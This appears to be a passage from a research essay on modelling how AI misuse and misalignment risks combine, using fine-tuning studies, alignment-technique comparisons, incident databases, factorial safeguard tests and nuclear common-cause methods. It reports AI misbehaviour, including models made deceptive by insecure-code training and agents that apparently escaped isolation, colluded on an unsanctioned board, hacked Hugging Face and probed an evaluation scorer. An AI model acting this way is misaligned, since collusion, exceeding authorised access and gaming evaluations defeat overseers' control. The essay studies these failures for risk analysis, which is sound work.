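| Test | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| Truthfulness | 63.5% | 83.0% |
| General alignment | 77.0% | 90.4% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 98.1% | 99.0% |

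Training on insecure code made the model much less honest but barely affected its refusals. The refusal test, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests, so the two failure rates correspond to about six and three failures, too few to show a real difference. Rao and colleagues also saw no strong effect on this test.

Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code model with one trained to accept harmful requests, and found that the second was much less prone to misaligned answers on ordinary questions. These results suggest that damage to either a model's refusal of harmful requests or its alignment can leave the other mostly intact. They are the best available evidence of weak dependence between misuse and misalignment, but they apply only within a single model and don't show whether a rushed developer would neglect both protections.

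Researchers can use this kind of data to estimate the overlap between two failures by counting how often they occur together. Across Schreiber and Goldstein's 23 combinations of open model and seed, insecure code significantly reduced general alignment in seven and truthfulness in 13. If the two failures were independent, about 7 × 13 ÷ 23 = 4 combinations would be expected to show both, and five did. This is no evidence of strong dependence, but the sample is small and both failures belong to the misalignment route.

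A newer benchmark could support the same calculation across routes. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and scored eight behaviors separately with 3,202 test items. Some behaviors concern misuse, such as giving dangerous information, while others, such as deception and hostility to humans, are closer to misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often differed in which behaviors had changed, so a single score would hide the dependence between the behaviors.

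An analyst could use the 104 combinations of model and dataset to check whether datasets that make a model more deceptive also make it more willing to give dangerous information. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that the random seed can determine whether an effect appears. Applying the answer to catastrophic risk would take a further step, because most of these tests measure what models write, not what they do with access to money, computers or laboratories.

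### Alignment techniques that fail together

Safety researchers often recommend defense in depth, which means using several protections so that one can work when another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates why dependence matters with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the failures always coincide.

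They compared seven alignment techniques by asking whether each would be vulnerable to seven conditions:

- developers won't accept the cost of safety
- AI capabilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps
- systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- AI systems collude
- someone accidentally or deliberately causes emergent misalignment
- judging a task is not much easier than doing it
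- systems apply their alignment training dangerously in new situations

| Technique | How it works | Vulnerable to | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the better ones | 5 | 0 |
| RLAIF | An AI system provides the ratings | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
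| Representation engineering | Developers alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 | 0 |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are the easiest to combine with current training methods, but they share five vulnerabilities. Debate and representation engineering share only one vulnerability, dangerous generalization, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining these two.

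Dung and Mai based these scores on argument rather than experiments, and they call their analysis exploratory. Some scores also conflict with their text. They warn that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as safe from both.

Estimating the correlation between two techniques' failures requires the probability of each condition that could defeat them and the chance that each technique fails when that condition occurs. Counting shared vulnerabilities is not enough, even if the scores are accurate. For example, RLAIF has all five of RLHF's vulnerabilities plus collusion. Suppose collusion occurs in 20% of futures, at least one of the other five conditions occurs in 2%, and each condition always defeats a vulnerable technique. Most of RLAIF's failures will then come from collusion, in futures where RLHF still works.

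The comparison also gives only indirect evidence about dependence between routes, because all seven techniques protect against misalignment. Suppose misalignment leads to catastrophe if and only if two techniques both fail, and each fails in 40% of futures. The misalignment route then has a probability of 16% if the failures are independent and 40% if they always coincide. But if the misuse route has a probability of 10%, the probability that both routes lead to catastrophe could be anywhere from 0% to 10% in either case.

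Two of the seven conditions suggest links between routes. Developers who won't accept the trade-offs of alignment may also skimp on safeguards against misuse, which would make competition a shared cause of misalignment and misuse. Anyone who deliberately causes emergent misalignment is misusing an AI system to make it misaligned.

### Incident databases

Incident records cover real deployments, but they rarely isolate the effect of one protection. The AI Incident Database has collected events since 2020, mostly from news reports. It groups reports about the same event into one entry, which analysts can then classify under different schemes. MIT's AI Risk Repository, for example, classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. If analysts must assign each event a single cause, they can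 calculate each cause's share of events, but their data will make the routes look mutually exclusive even when several contributed.

A modeler could avoid this by coding each event as yes or no for every route, but the record would also need a judgment about what would have happened without each cause. For example, a criminal's request and a model's hidden goals might both have contributed to a harm. If both were necessary, blocking either route would have prevented the harm. If each was enough alone, the harm would still have happened with one route blocked. Only the second case belongs in the overlap as defined here.

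An incident from July 2026 shows how hard this coding can be. During a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research organization METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

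| Route | Reason to code it "yes" | Reason to code it "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The agents acted outside the test | Agents that didn't know this made a mistake, by Shah and colleagues' definition |
| Misuse | People had set the agents hacking tasks | Nobody asked them to attack this company |
| Structural | The isolation between agents failed | A failed technical control isn't necessarily an institutional failure |

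Two careful analysts could code the event differently. Even if they agreed that it involved both misalignment and structural failure, it might not count as overlap, because either better isolation or better-behaved agents alone might have prevented it. It should also count as one observation rather than 700, because the agents were communicating with one another.

Incident databases also distort how often the routes seem to occur together, because they leave out cases where nothing went wrong. Suppose that, in 1,000 deployments, misalignment causes an incident in 200 and misuse in 100, independently of each other. Then 20 deployments have both kinds of incident, 180 have only misalignment, 80 have only misuse and 720 have neither. The database contains only the 280 deployments with an incident. Among these, misalignment occurs in 20% of those with misuse and 100% of those without it, so the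 two routes appear to be strongly negatively correlated.

News coverage can push the result in the opposite direction. If journalists report half of the incidents with both failures and a tenth of the rest, the database will contain 10 incidents with both failures, 18 with only misalignment and 8 with only misuse. Misalignment then appears in 10 of the 18 misuse incidents, or 56%, instead of the true 20%. Collecting more news reports would not correct either error. To correct them, companies would have to report incidents from a defined set of deployments, including how many of those deployments had no incidents.

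### Testing two safeguards together

A factorial experiment tests every combination of two or more treatments. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is close to this design. It describes four models with different initial training, each of which then received three kinds of harmful fine-tuning. Before the fine-tuning, the model that had seen extra examples of well-behaved AI had a substantially lower rate of misalignment. Afterwards, all four models were misaligned to a comparable degree. The benefit of the initial training therefore depended on the fine-tuning, which is an interaction, but both treatments concern misalignment rather than different routes.

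An experiment across routes would use one safeguard against misuse, such as a filter on users' requests, and one against misalignment, such as a monitor that stops an agent's unauthorized actions. Researchers would randomly assign simulated tasks to have neither safeguard, one of them or both. If each safeguard worked perfectly and left the other route unchanged, the running example with partial overlap would give these failure rates:

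| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 26.5% | 20% |
| Monitor | 10% | 0% |

The overlap is the sum of the two rates with one safeguard, minus the rates with neither and with both: 20% + 10% − 26.5% − 0% = 3.5%. Imperfect safeguards make the result smaller. If the filter and the monitor each stop a random half of the failures on their route, the calculation gives only a quarter of the overlap, about 0.9 points. An analyst who didn't correct for this would conclude that the routes were much less dependent than they are.

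Researchers can measure the overlap more efficiently by recording both kinds of failure in the group with neither safeguard. To distinguish a joint failure rate of 2%, as expected under independence, from one of 3.5%, the number of trials they need is approximately

n = [(1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.035 × 0.965)) ÷ (0.035 − 0.02)]²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The two terms in the numerator are 0.274 and 0.154, so n = (0.428 ÷ 0.015)², or about 820. A standard correction for small counts raises this to about 880, so 850 is reasonable for planning.

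This calculation assumes that researchers already know the separate failure rates, 20% for misalignment and 10% for misuse. If they record each failure separately, they can instead compare the misalignment rate in tests with a misuse failure (35%) and without one (18%). By the same approximation, this requires only about 560 trials. If they record only whether any harm occurred and calculate the overlap from all four groups, they need about 16,000 trials per group.

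The groups with one safeguard are still useful, because they show whether a safeguard against one route affects the other route. For example, if a filter rejects a request, the user might rephrase it as a longer task that gives an agent more freedom, which could raise the rate of misalignment failures from 20% to 22%. Detecting this increase would take about 6,500 trials per group.

These figures all assume independent trials, but repeated answers from one model are not independent. Domingues and colleagues collect 10 answers to each open-ended prompt. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, those 10 give only as much information as 1.8 independent answers, and matching 850 independent trials would take about 4,700 answers. The problem is worse for conclusions about AI models in general. Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated more than a million responses, but from only 13 models.

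Random assignment also can't reveal the effects of a driver that is the same in every test. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that competitive pressure raises the misalignment probability from 10% to 30% and the misuse probability from 5% to 15%. If researchers run all their tests at one company under high pressure, they will find an overlap of 30% × 15% = 4.5%, which is what independence predicts. They would conclude that the routes are independent, although they are dependent across futures with and without pressure. To detect that dependence, researchers would need to repeat the experiment at companies under different amounts of pressure, or at the same company over several years.

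### Common-cause failures in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have estimated dependence for decades without relying on a record of meltdowns. Jackson and colleagues describe the 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. A fault tree might include two backup pumps, either of which could cool the reactor. Multiplying their failure probabilities gives the wrong answer if one maintenance error could disable both.

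Karl Fleming proposed a simple correction in the same year called the beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with its backups. Suppose plant records show 180 occasions when one pump failed alone and 10 when both failed from a shared cause. That is 200 pump failures, 20 of them from a shared cause, so beta is 20 ÷ 200 = 0.1.

If each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. With a beta of 0.1, a shared cause disables both about once in 1,000 attempts, and separate failures coincide about once in 12,000. Together, these make joint failure about 11 times as frequent as under independence. In the Clayton formula, this corresponds to a σ of about 0.08.

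Engineers need many failures to estimate beta well. If failures were independent observations, estimating a beta of 0.1 to within 0.03 would take nearly 400 of them, or almost 40,000 attempts to start a pump with a 1% failure rate. Nuclear plants can supply this much data because they regularly test their backup equipment. The US has had roughly 100 reactors operating for most of the period since the mid-1980s, or about 1,000 reactor-years per decade. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's database of common-cause failures draws on events since 1980, a period with more than 4,000 reactor-years.

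AI developers could collect similar data by recording every test in which a misuse filter, an agent monitor or both failed, and investigating whether joint failures had a shared cause. For example, both safeguards might depend on the same model, or the same overworked team might maintain them. As with the pumps, the data would come from minor failures, long before any disaster.

However, the estimates would carry over less well. Pumps change little from year to year, but developers replace AI models within months, so old failures may not represent new systems. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the nuclear method assumes engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail, while AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their errors.

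More dependence between protections against misuse and misalignment lowers the total risk if their separate failure rates stay the same, because either failure alone can cause a disaster. The opposite is true of two pumps that back each other up, where a disaster requires both to fail and a higher beta makes it more likely.

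## Reporting results when the dependence is unknown

Nobody has yet run the experiments that could measure dependence between routes, so a modeler who reports a single total has chosen a value for the dependence without evidence. The modeler can instead report the upper and lower limits on the total that hold under any dependence, followed by the totals for several values of σ.

### Bounds first, then a sweep

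In the running example, total risk is between 20% and 30%, and it is 28% if the routes are independent. Blocking misuse would lower the total by 0 to 10 percentage points, and blocking misalignment would lower it by 10 to 20. These ranges come from the Fréchet bounds, so they don't require a copula.

Which end of the range matters depends on the decision. A regulator who wants to know whether total risk exceeds a legal maximum should use 30%, the figure for mutually exclusive routes. But assuming mutually exclusive routes also gives the highest estimate of what each intervention would achieve, so a modeler who wants to be cautious about both total risk and the effects of interventions has to report both ends. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that enforcing a threshold may require upper-bound estimates, while rougher estimates may be enough to rank safeguards.

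Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell for how fully an assessment describes uncertainty. An assessment near the bottom gives only a worst case, one in the middle gives a single best estimate, and one at the top gives a family of risk curves whose spread shows how far the sources disagree. A table with one row for each value of σ applies the same idea to dependence.

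The route probabilities are also uncertain, so the modeler should vary them too. Suppose the probability of misalignment is between 10% and 30% and the probability of misuse is between 5% and 15%. If the routes are independent, total risk ranges from 14.5% to 40.5%, a spread of 26 points. Varying only the dependence changes the total by just 10 points. But the two uncertainties matter equally for the benefit of blocking misuse. That benefit ranges from 3.5 to 13.5 points when the probabilities vary under independence, and from 0 to 10 points when the dependence varies and the probabilities keep their original values. A modeler who checks only the total could wrongly conclude that dependence hardly matters.

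### A choice between two interventions

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programs. The first would cut the misalignment risk from 20% to 12%, and the second would eliminate the 10% misuse risk. The table gives the total risk in percent, calculated with the Clayton formula.

| σ | Neither program | Cut misalignment | Remove misuse | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 30 | 22 | 20 | Remove misuse |
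| 2 | 28.9 | 21.4 | 20 | Remove misuse |
| 1 | 28 | 20.8 | 20 | Remove misuse |
| 0.5 | 26.5 | 19.8 | 20 | Cut misalignment |
| 0.25 | 24.5 | 18.4 | 20 | Cut misalignment |
| 0.1 | 21.7 | 15.9 | 20 | Cut misalignment |
| 0 | 20 | 12 | 20 | Cut misalignment |

Removing misuse is better above a σ of about 0.55, and cutting misalignment is better below it. As the overlap grows, removing misuse reduces the total by less, while the cut to misalignment reduces it by between 5.8 and 8 points at every value of σ.

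The same choice can be described without a copula. After the first program, total risk is 12% + 10% minus the remaining overlap, so it is below 20% only if the overlap is more than 2 points. For the overlap to be that large, misalignment would still have to lead to catastrophe in more than 20 of every 100 misuse futures, compared with 12 if the routes were independent. An expert can judge whether the true number is likely to be above or below 20 without knowing what σ is.

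The switching point of 0.55 depends on two other assumptions, one of which is the copula family. With the ordinary Clayton copula, Kendall's tau at the switching point is about 0.29. With the flipped version, which makes the most dangerous futures coincide, it is only about 0.06, so even slight positive dependence is enough to favor cutting misalignment.

The other assumption is that removing misuse leaves the misalignment risk unchanged. If removing misuse raised that risk by one percentage point, perhaps because society would get fewer warnings, the second program would leave a risk of 21%. The switching point would then rise to about 1.2, and cutting misalignment would be better even if the routes were independent.

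A government that can't wait for better evidence can assign a weight to each row and average the resulting risks. It should not average σ itself, because that can change which program looks better. Suppose σ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.25. The first program, which cuts misalignment, then leaves an average risk of 19.6% and is slightly better. If the government instead averages the two values of σ to get 0.625, the first program leaves a risk of 20.2% and seems slightly worse.

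### When the ranking never changes

Now suppose the first program would cut misalignment from 20% to 8%. Total risk afterwards would be at least 10%, because misuse remains, and at most 18%. Removing misuse instead would leave 20%. The first program is better whatever the dependence, so the government doesn't need to know σ, choose a copula or consult experts about the overlap.

In general, if a program cuts the probability of one route by at least as many percentage points as the total probability of another, that program is at least as good as one that removes the other route, provided that neither program affects the route it doesn't target. The modeler can check whether the cut is large enough by subtraction, before estimating dependence.

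In this example, removing misuse can't be better than cutting misalignment under every possible dependence, however small the cut, because removing misuse achieves nothing if the routes are nested. But the cases where it isn't better can be unlikely. With a cut from 20% to 19%, removing misuse is better under the Clayton formula unless σ is below about 0.07. A modeler could then reasonably recommend removing misuse, while stating the exception.

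### How much dependence to model

Touzet and colleagues want modelers to represent dependence explicitly. They argue that risks from complex technology usually arise from interactions, so analysts can't simply add up the failure probabilities of separate parts. In one arrangement they describe, regulators would require developers to use "dependency-aware" models, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare those results with preset limits.

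Jackson and colleagues also object to assuming independence, but they warn that modeling the links can add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. Ten parameters already form 45 pairs, and they see this burden as a strong practical reason to keep models small. The two papers disagree more about whether modeling the links is practical than about whether independence should be assumed. Two SaferAI researchers, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, worked on both papers.

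If each route either leads to catastrophe or doesn't, counting pairs understates the number of estimates needed, because three or more routes can also coincide. A complete description of the dependence requires probabilities for 26 overlaps if there are five routes and 1,013 if there are ten, and nobody could obtain that many credible estimates from experts.

A model can include dependence with fewer parameters. If one yes-or-no driver, such as a race between developers, accounts for all the dependence, ten routes need only 21 numbers, one for the chance of a race and two for each route. A sweep over σ adds one parameter, which the modeler varies instead of claiming to know its value. The warning from Jackson and colleagues therefore applies much more strongly to a model with 45 estimated correlations than to a sweep. However, a single σ treats every pair of routes alike, and a single driver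 leaves out every other connection between them.

Partial knowledge can also narrow the range. If experts are confident only that the routes aren't negatively dependent, total risk in the running example is between 20% and 28%, and blocking misuse lowers it by at most 8 points. If they are confident that the routes aren't positively dependent, blocking misuse lowers total risk more than cutting misalignment to 12% does, whatever the value of σ.

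### Several models instead of one

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe increasingly agreed that the field should expect to use several risk models. Different models suit different policy questions, and comparing them can show which conclusions depend on a particular assumption. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage but still rank two safeguards in the same order, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that a consistent ranking may matter more for decisions than accurate totals.

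Agreement between models is reassuring only if they make different assumptions about how the routes depend on each other. Three teams could use a premise chain, a fault tree and a simulation, all with independent routes, and all three would recommend removing misuse in the example above. A fourth team that modelled competitive pressure as a strong common driver might recommend cutting misalignment. Any collection of models should therefore include at least one with strong positive dependence and at least one in which the routes partly exclude each other.

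Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging across models. Weather forecasters do this, giving more weight to models that have predicted well. AI risk modelers can't calculate such weights for catastrophes, because they have no outcomes to compare with the predictions. Any weights would be expert judgments, so a report should give each model's result as well as the average.

### The objection that the numbers are false precision

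Many people doubt that anyone should put numbers on these risks. Jan and Charbel's *A Call for Better Risk Modelling* favors more quantitative work but lists the objections that risk models work best where there are records of past failures, which don't exist for existential threats, and that estimates from experts and superforecasters can differ by a factor of 100. Workshop participants also worried about detailed models, which Jackson and colleagues say can give "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. Touzet and colleagues support quantification but caution that people tend to give precise-looking numbers too much weight.

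The objection applies most strongly to the inputs. If one group puts misuse at 10% and another at 0.1%, no analysis of dependence will reconcile the two estimates. The analysis may not be worth doing for the second group, because the overlap can't exceed the smaller route probability, so it can't change their total by more than 0.1 percentage points. The objection also applies to decimal places. A total of 26.5% is useful for checking a formula, but a report to a minister should give a range of 20% to 30%.

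Reporting the numbers separately doesn't avoid assumptions about dependence. Someone who reads that misalignment is 20% and misuse is 10% will probably add them, which assumes that the routes are mutually exclusive. Verbal ratings have the same problem. A company that rates one risk "high" and another "moderate," then calls the overall risk "high," has taken the larger of the two, which is the rule for nested routes. A team that evaluates each safeguard separately and adds up the benefits assumes that each benefit is unaffected by the other safeguards. Readers can't challenge these rules if they are left unstated, even though the rules give very different answers about what to do.

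This reply justifies stating the rule and trying others, but not confidence in any one value of σ. A report whose conclusion holds at σ = 0.5 but not at σ = 0.6 is of little use to a policymaker.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, commit to analyzing each "systemic risk" from a model, including four that it names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control corresponds roughly to the misalignment route and the other three mostly to misuse. The structural route isn't among the four, although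 companies must also consider wider risks such as concentration of power.

For each risk, companies must use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods," build on written scenarios and take account of the information they have gathered. This measure doesn't mention interactions between risks. Companies can give their estimates as numbers or as labels such as "moderate."

According to an appendix to the chapter, the types of risk overlap in some cases. The appendix also lists "compounding or cascading", meaning that one risk can trigger others, among the characteristics that companies consider when identifying risks. In a Bayesian network, such a trigger would be an arrow from one risk to another. Companies also work from a shared list of risk sources, such as the ability to evade human oversight, so the same source can enter the analysis of several risks. But the chapter doesn't require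 companies to estimate how much that source makes the risks coincide.

The gap matters most when a company decides whether to release a model. The company has to show that each risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, but the chapter contains no rule for combining the individual risks. Suppose a company chose to use probabilities, put each of the four named risks at 1% and set a limit of 2% for the total. The total could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, so the company could pass or fail its own test depending on the rule it picked. The chapter does require a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment, so a careful company could use 4%.

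The Code's phrase "state-of-the-art" might eventually require companies to model dependence. Jan and Charbel argue that it gives outside researchers influence, because companies that follow the Code should have to adopt better methods as they appear. The European Commission's text defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a company can't defend an assumption of independence just because most models make it. But Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what counts as the state of the art in AI risk modeling. A regulator who wanted companies to model dependence would therefore have a reasonable argument under the present wording, but no clear rule to enforce.

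### What a model report should disclose

Companies that sign the Code already have to give the EU's AI Office a report with the results of their risk modeling, a justification for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A change in the assumed dependence could be one of those conditions. The public may see only a summary, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

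Secrecy is a weak reason for leaving out the combining rule, because a company could publish how it combined the routes without revealing which step of a biological attack it considers easiest. Participants in the workshop supported tiered disclosure, in which the public sees general findings and trusted technical bodies see the sensitive details. Some thought that a model's structure was often more useful to share than its parameter values, which can be more sensitive.

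Jackson and colleagues also recommend that modelers record the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it, so that they know what to revisit when something changes. That record should include the assumption about dependence. If developers agreed to stop racing, for example, a σ chosen to represent the effects of competition would be out of date.

A report on a model with several routes should disclose at least:

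- the routes it covers and leaves out, the definition of catastrophe, the time horizon, and whether the figures are route probabilities or cause shares
- the rule that combines the routes, including any copula, and the lowest and highest totals possible under other rules
- the common drivers, which routes each one affects, and any that the modeler considered but left out
- the effect of blocking each route, alone and together with the others, with any expected side effects on the remaining routes (stated directly, because readers who subtract rounded totals can get it badly wrong)
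- the range of σ tried, the reason for its limits, and any value at which the recommended policy changes
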